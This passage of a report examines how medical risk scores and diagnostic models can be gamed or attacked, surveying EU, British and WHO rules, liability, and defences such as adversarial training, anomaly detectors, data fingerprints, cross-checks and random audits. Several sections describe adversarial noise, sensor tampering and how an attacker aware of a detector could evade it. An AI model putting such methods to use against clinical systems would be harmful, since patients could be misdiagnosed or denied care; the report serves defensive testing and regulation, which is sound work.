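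In June 2025 the EU's device regulators and its AI Board published joint guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), on how the EU's medical device and AI laws fit together. According to a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL (2025), the essential safeguards include resilience to adversarial inputs, continuous performance monitoring and secure updates, and protection should cover the models, datasets and algorithms as well as the device's software. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't define a minimum level of resilience. Its main practical benefit may be that manufacturers can no longer easily claim to be unaware of the problem.

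Technical standards could set the missing pass mark. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In July 2026, the EU was still citing late standards as a reason for delay. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together and, by 1 August 2027, to publish guidelines on combining the two.

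The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on connected products, covers some software that isn't a medical device, such as insurance-pricing products. If such a product meets the Act's security requirements, regulators will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This saves the developer from proving the same thing twice, but protection against adversarial examples will then depend on how thoroughly the developer considered them under the more general law.

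### Britain, the device regulators' forum and the WHO

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain under regulations from 2002, which derive from older European law. Under these regulations, manufacturers must manage risks and validate software. Stricter rules on monitoring products after sale took effect in June 2025. Neither set of rules mentions adversarial examples. In a 2024 policy paper on AI, the MHRA adopted the government's principle of "safety, security and robustness", but manufacturers can't work out from such a broad principle which attacks to test.

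In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They include good security practices, test data independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. A developer could reasonably decide that clinically relevant conditions for a triage model include patients exaggerating their pain, since real patients do. But the principles don't include such a test, and a developer could follow all ten using only honest records.

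The World Health Organization's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), which advises governments, lists cybersecurity threats among the risks that developers should manage. It also recommends documentation, good data and validation on patients from outside the original dataset. Outside validation helps find accidental failures, but it would reveal gaming only if people at the new hospital had already learned how the score works and someone compared their entries with the patients' true condition.

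### What medical organisations recommend

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, addresses manipulation more directly than these international texts. Its principles for AI call for strong protection against manipulated inputs and malicious attacks. They also recommend comparing a system's outputs with its normal behaviour and teaching users to report anything suspicious. The AMA presents doctors as people who might notice an attack, but its principles don't cover doctors who enter misleading data themselves, as many admitted doing in the 1998 survey.

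The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations recommend that hospitals protect their data, test AI tools for risk and bias, monitor the tools' performance and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital's monitoring could catch gaming that a manufacturer would miss, because the hospital can compare scores with its own patients' charts. To catch it, the hospital would have to check whether the inputs were true as well as whether the predictions were accurate.

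The FUTURE-AI guideline for researchers, which 117 experts published in 2025, is useful because it covers a model's inputs, although it isn't designed to detect attacks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance when the input data vary, and it recommends testing a model on the variation that different equipment, staff, patients and hospitals produce. A model could pass those tests and still fail on noise calculated to mislead it.

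TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It says researchers should describe who made any measurement that depends on judgement, and explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. A reader could then tell which inputs would be easiest to game. The checklist has no item on estimating how often people would game them.

| Text | Deliberate manipulation | Binding? | Evidence it asks for |
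|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Names poisoning and adversarial examples | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate robustness and security; no pass mark |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Unauthorised access and foreseeable misuse | Yes | Risk management, testing, monitoring after sale |
| *MDCG 2025-6* | Names adversarial inputs | No | Safeguards for models and data, continuous monitoring |
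| British device rules | Nothing specific to AI | Yes | Risk management, validation, monitoring after sale |
| Device regulators' ten principles | Security in general | No | Independent test data, clinically relevant tests |
| WHO considerations | Cybersecurity threats in general | No | Documentation, outside validation |
| AMA principles | Manipulated inputs and malicious attacks | No | Monitoring for abnormal outputs |
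| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Data security in general | No | Risk and bias checks, local monitoring |
| FUTURE-AI | Robustness advice concerns ordinary variation | No | Tests across equipment, patients and hospitals |
| TRIPOD+AI | No | Only where a journal requires it | Full reporting of data, inputs and performance |

### Who should be liable?

In November 2026 the AMA called for liability protection for doctors who use AI. Its existing policy says responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a system's risks and prevent the harm. The developer would usually be responsible for poisoned training data, because it chose the data. If a hospital sent a false report of dialysis, the hospital would be responsible, because the developer has no access to the patient.

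A doctor who treats patients in the order of a risk score has a good case for protection from liability if a colleague secretly falsified the score, because she had no reason to doubt it. The colleague has no such case, but a law that protected every doctor who "used AI" might cover both of them unless it excluded people who knowingly enter false data. Such a law could also leave a patient who was moved down the queue with nobody to sue, if the treating doctor were immune and the developer could show that its software had worked correctly.

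## What makes a score harder to game?

No single defence covers every kind of gaming. Adversarial training and anomaly detectors deal with calculated changes to the input. A digital fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since it was created. None of these helps when a nurse, a billing office or a patient enters a false value in the ordinary way, which is how people have usually gamed scores. Hospitals and payers have to deal with that by choosing inputs carefully and checking what people enter.

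### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss on the records as they are. Adversarial training first searches for the most damaging permitted version x′ of each record, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights w to do well on that version:

Choose w to minimise E[max L(f(x′; w), y)]

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used a common variant on five sets of small medical images. It combines the loss on the unaltered image with a penalty if the model's answer changes when someone alters the image. They allowed changes of up to 0.016 per value. These are the results for the two sets where they give the loss of accuracy in full:

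| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, blurred or otherwise degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, blurred or otherwise degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Under a strong combination of attacks, the ordinary models were right at most 0.04% of the time on any of the five sets, while the adversarially trained models were right between 57% and 74% of the time. The attacks targeted the defended models directly, so the defence didn't depend on keeping the attacker ignorant of the model.

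The lost accuracy came from the kind of pattern Wiedeman and Wang described, which predicts the diagnosis but means nothing to a person. To show that models use such patterns, Mouton and colleagues added invisible noise to each training image until a model gave a different diagnosis, then labelled the image with that wrong diagnosis. Every label would have looked wrong to a specialist. Yet a new model trained only on these images correctly classified 59% of ordinary tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing.

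Adversarial training also helped with degraded images in four of the five datasets, so a hospital with varied scanners might want it even if nobody attacks its models. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the ordinary models had no training on blurred images, which might have closed some of the gap.

The method can't protect a score from a plain false answer. To make the invented triage score withstand every possible pain answer, training would have to reduce the weight on pain to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the question.

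### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector screens a model's inputs and flags those that look unlike ordinary data. It does not change the model, which remains as easy to fool as before. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that protection is not guaranteed when the detector misses an attack.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested attack detectors for models that predict blood glucose, death in hospital and sepsis. They assumed an attacker breaks into the link between a sensor and a phone app and alters a glucose reading, heart rate or pacemaker rate, keeping it within the range a body could produce. A falsely high glucose reading could lead to a dangerous dose of insulin.

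Developers usually train an attack detector on genuine readings from every patient. But if some of those patients often have high glucose, the detector will accept a falsely high reading as genuine. ROAST therefore simulates an attack on each patient, keeps only the patients it affects less, and trains the detector on their readings plus some attacked examples. For glucose, that left three of 12 patients.

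Compared with ordinary training, ROAST raised the share of attacks caught by an average of 16.2% when the attacker could only query the model, and by 3.93% when the attacker had its weights. These gains are relative, so a detector that caught 50% of attacks would catch about 58% after a 16.2% gain. In a wider comparison of four attacks and five detectors, the share caught among the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%. Against projected gradient descent, though, ROAST caught 62%, slightly less than the 65% caught by detectors trained with attacked examples on all patients.

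One type of detector also raised more false alarms. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 60% to 39% when the attacker used the single-step gradient method. The attackers in these tests did not know a detector existed. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew could search for changes that fool both the model and the detector.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses a simpler method for scans, which adds a little random noise to the image and runs the model again. Random noise hardly affects the prediction for an ordinary image, but it tends to disrupt an attacker's carefully calculated noise and move the prediction back towards the right answer. The detector flags any image whose prediction moves unusually far.

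The detector flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones, averaged across chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Those figures exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. In a chest X-ray test that included these, it detected 86.1% of attacked images, though a failed attack does less harm.

These attackers had the model's weights but weren't trying to evade the detector. They also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which leaves an image close to the model's dividing line, where a little noise can change the diagnosis back. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep altering the image until noise no longer reversed the wrong diagnosis. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that such an attack would be hard to make, but they didn't try one.

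If attacks are rare, even a 3% false-positive rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose someone has altered 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans. The detector would flag nine or ten of those and about 300 unaltered ones, so only about 3% of the flagged scans would have been altered.

### Fingerprints for data

Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a fingerprint of each image when it is taken. This fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing one pixel produces a completely different string. An insurer that later receives a photograph of a mole could recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one. This would reveal even the faintest calculated noise and, unlike a detector, would work regardless of how the attacker made it.

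A clinic that controls the fingerprints could alter a photograph before fingerprinting it, so the camera would have to produce the fingerprint itself and send it somewhere the clinic can't edit. Cropping or compressing an image also changes its fingerprint, so the hospital would need to keep the original file or a log of permitted changes. Finlayson and colleagues accept that this requires suitable computer systems, and they suggest extending the rules that already govern American hospital laboratories.

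A matching fingerprint shows only that the data haven't changed since they were recorded. If a nurse counts 21 breaths a minute and types 20, the system stores a valid fingerprint of the 20. A false report of dialysis would also pass the check, as would a real photograph of somebody else's mole.

### Inputs that are costly to fake

A developer can make false entries less useful by relying more on inputs that are hard to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this idea outside medicine, with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones, and a model used those records to predict characteristics such as income. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than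 calls.

They then built a model that took these costs into account, and offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the standard models' performance by 23% on average, but the new model's by only about 8%. A health score might do worse, because a patient in pain has more at stake than a small cash prize and can give a different answer with no effort.

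*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for the same approach. The more a decision depends on data that people can manipulate, the less informative the data become, so the decision-maker should commit to giving them less weight than their past accuracy would justify. The commitment is necessary because once patients answer honestly, a department will be tempted to give their answers more weight again.

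In the invented triage score, each point of pain adds 0.3 to z. Suppose the department cuts this to 0.1 and changes the constant from −6 to −5.2, so that a patient with a heart rate of 90 and a reported pain of 4 still has a risk of 0.23. At that heart rate, even a reported pain of 10 now gives a risk of only 0.35, too low to set off the alert at 0.40. But a patient who truthfully reports an 8 now has a risk of 0.31 instead of 0.50, and would need a heart rate of 100 to set off the alert.

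A more drastic option is to drop an input altogether, as Medicare did with some billing codes in V28, its revised payment formula. Dropping pain from a triage score would be riskier because it could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill.

### Checking what people enter

Software can compare an entry with other evidence that should exist if the entry is true. A patient with diabetes will usually have a blood sugar test or a prescription on file, and a patient on dialysis will have treatment records. This makes a false entry harder to pass off, because someone has to falsify several records, perhaps in different departments. The check works poorly for symptoms such as pain, and it can't detect a true diagnosis that someone recorded only because it pays.

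An analyst can also look for an unexpectedly large number of cases just past a threshold. Suppose an insurer approves care at an estimate of 0.50 and receives 100 requests with estimates between 0.48 and 0.52. If nobody is adjusting the records, about half should fall on each side. If 65 are above the threshold, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would put 65 or more there less than once in 500 such samples.

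A pile-up at the threshold still doesn't prove gaming. Staff may honestly round a measurement, or measure again when a patient is close to the threshold. The pile-up also can't identify which requests are false, because about 50 of the 65 would have been there anyway. People who exaggerate by a wide margin leave no pile-up. In the triage example, a patient who says 10 when 7 would be enough won't appear near the threshold.

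A random audit can find false entries wherever they fall. If 2% of a hospital's records are false, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

This assumes that the auditor recognises every false record. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance falls to about 87%.

Finding one false record is much easier than making falsification unprofitable. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, 200 of them false. A sample of 200 gives each false record a 2% chance of being checked. At that rate, a false diagnosis in the earlier cost-benefit example would still earn $2,740 on average. The auditor would have to check around 2,500 records to reach the break-even chance of about 25%.

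Alternatively, the payer can apply the sample's error rate to all 10,000 records, as CMS has tried to do in its Medicare audits. But a sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 2%, the sample will usually contain between one and eight false records, so the hospital might repay anywhere from a quarter to twice what it owes. A larger sample would be fairer to both sides.

### Secret or published formulas

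Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to work out which entry would change a decision. In what Björkegren and colleagues call the industry approach, a company hides its rule and retrains the model from time to time as people learn to game it. In their simulations, repeated retraining sometimes settled slowly or not at all. They also cite a study of a Colombian programme in which local officials learned the eligibility rule for benefits. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

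However, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that disclosing a rule creates a real opportunity for gaming only in limited situations. A patient whose date of birth is on file gains nothing from learning that age raises a score. Patients could exaggerate their pain if they knew it raised the score, but most could guess that without seeing the formula.

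A secret formula may also give the most capable gamers an advantage, because a hospital chain that sends an insurer thousands of claims can learn more from refusals than a patient who makes one request. Secrecy prevents patients and doctors from noticing mistakes, too. For scores that decide who gets treatment, it seems better to publish the inputs and weights and keep secret which records an auditor will check. Choosing those records at random means nobody can know them in advance.

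### The price for honest patients

Every defence can make things worse for some people who have done nothing wrong, especially those with unusual readings.

| Defence | What it can stop | Honest patients who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small calculated changes | Those the more accurate model would have diagnosed correctly |
| Anomaly detector | Inputs unlike the training data | Those with rare conditions or irregular readings |
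| Fingerprint | Changes made after capture | Those whose files someone corrected for a good reason |
| Less weight on easily faked inputs | Exaggerated answers | Those whose main symptom no instrument can measure |
| Cross-check | Diagnoses without a test or treatment | Those who couldn't afford the test or the drug |
| Pile-up test | Entries adjusted to just pass | Those whose true score is just past the threshold |
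| Random audit | Entries that other evidence contradicts | Those whose doctors keep poor notes |

How much these patients lose depends on what happens after a flag. In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the patient can review a suspicious reading and the sensor can measure again, so a flag does little harm. An insurer that automatically refused every flagged claim would do far more damage with the same detector. For a sepsis alert, staff should treat the patient first and investigate the entry later. A transplant centre has a stronger reason to check the entry before surgery, because a transplanted organ can't be reassigned to another patient.

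### A test plan for a hospital or developer

In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) argue that the description of a medical AI product should include its threat model. They want vendors to share their robustness tests and hospitals to examine the whole process in which they use the software. The following plan applies that advice to gaming, using the invented triage score as an example, regardless of what the law requires.

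1. Name who gains from a higher or lower score. Patients want to be seen sooner, and an overworked nurse may want fewer alerts.
2. List what each of them can change, and by how much. A patient can add several points of pain. A nurse can change any entry, but a pulse far from the monitor's reading would stand out.
3. Apply those changes to past records, leaving everything else as it was. Include changes that lower the score.
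4. Count how many decisions flip, and find out which input is responsible.
5. Before launch, record how often each value occurs. Afterwards, watch for pile-ups and compare a random sample of entries with the patients' charts.

Suppose that patients with a heart rate of 90 who don't set off the alert have pain answers spread evenly from 0 to 6. Adding 3 points to the pain answer sets off the alert for those who answered 4, 5 or 6, or 43% of the group. Adding 5 beats per minute to the heart rate sets it off only for those who answered 6, or 14%. The department should therefore check pain first, perhaps by having a nurse ask about it again before the patient moves up the queue.

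Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) offer a free tool for the third and fourth steps, AURORA, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. It counts how many predictions change, which doesn't require knowing the right answers, and gives less weight to attacks that produce impossible or far-fetched records. For example, it treats a record as invalid if it has two values in a field that allows only one. Silva and colleagues demonstrated it on software that detects computer intrusions. Its general measure of distance contains no medical knowledge, so a hospital would have to add its own limits, such as how much sodium can change in an hour.

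*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a test that adds random noise to a patient's creatinine readings, leaves blood pressure and other signs of circulation unchanged, and measures how far a sepsis model's treatment recommendation moves. The test can show that a model relies too heavily on one laboratory value. A test for gaming should replace the random noise with the change that someone with a motive to manipulate the score would choose.

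A hospital needs to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Mercolli and colleagues borrow a method from radiotherapy that rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how likely it is, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings. In their imaging example, a model that isn't robust gets the highest total, 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. They rated likelihood at 3 because they assumed that nobody attacks on purpose. If the first step of the plan identified people with a strong motive, a hospital might double that rating, raising the total to 480.

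### Can AI agents do the testing?

Many hospitals have nobody who can write such tests. AI agents might help, since two of the three that Eniolade tested completed every security audit. One of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took about 25 minutes to cover all six prediction models in the study. The third agent, GPT-4o, failed in seven runs. In five it stopped before writing a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it measured everything correctly but combined the results wrongly.

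Eniolade combines four measures from each audit into a score out of 100: resistance to a gradient attack (35%), whether the model's outputs reveal which patients were in its training data (25%), whether its predicted risks match real outcomes (20%), and how much a patient's record must change before the prediction does (20%). A model needs 80 to count as ready for use and 65 for conditional approval. Of the three models that predicted death in hospital, the one with adversarial training scored 77.7 and the other two scored below 60.

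A hospital shouldn't rely on that total to judge whether people can game a score. The weights and pass marks are Eniolade's own, and 45% of the total comes from privacy and the accuracy of the stated risks. A model that got no marks for the gradient attack but full marks for everything else would total 65 and get conditional approval.

The agents followed written instructions, so the study shows only that they can carry out a test somebody has already designed. It doesn't show whether they can work out who would want to game a particular score, or which false entries a nurse would believe.

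### Act now or wait?

Finlayson and colleagues compare deciding when to build these defences to a choice the early internet's designers faced. The designers kept the network simple and left many problems for users at its edges to solve as they arose, an approach known as the "procrastination principle". In medicine, this would mean waiting to defend against adversarial attacks until hospitals have settled on their algorithms and how to use them.

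Acting early could make systems more resilient before anyone gets hurt, but it could also commit hospitals to defences against the wrong attacker and to cumbersome rules that slow down useful software. Finlayson and colleagues think that banning vulnerable algorithms until they are robust might do more harm than good, because they could help millions of patients and full robustness isn't close. They also warn that defending is harder than attacking, since defenders must prepare for every possible attack and an attacker needs only one that works. They favour modest steps such as fingerprints.

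The case for waiting is strongest for adversarial training, because it can make a score less accurate for every patient from the first day, and nobody has yet confirmed a technical attack on a medical score for gain. If such an attack is confirmed, a developer can retrain the model, although hospitals are slow to update their systems. An insurer that decides payments from images sent by clinics has more reason to act early than a hospital whose radiologists check their own patients' scans.

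There is much less reason to delay cross-checks and random audits, because people already falsify entries. File fingerprints and logs of who changed an entry also need to be in place early, because if a hospital starts keeping them only after it suspects an attack, investigators will have no original fingerprints to compare with the older files.
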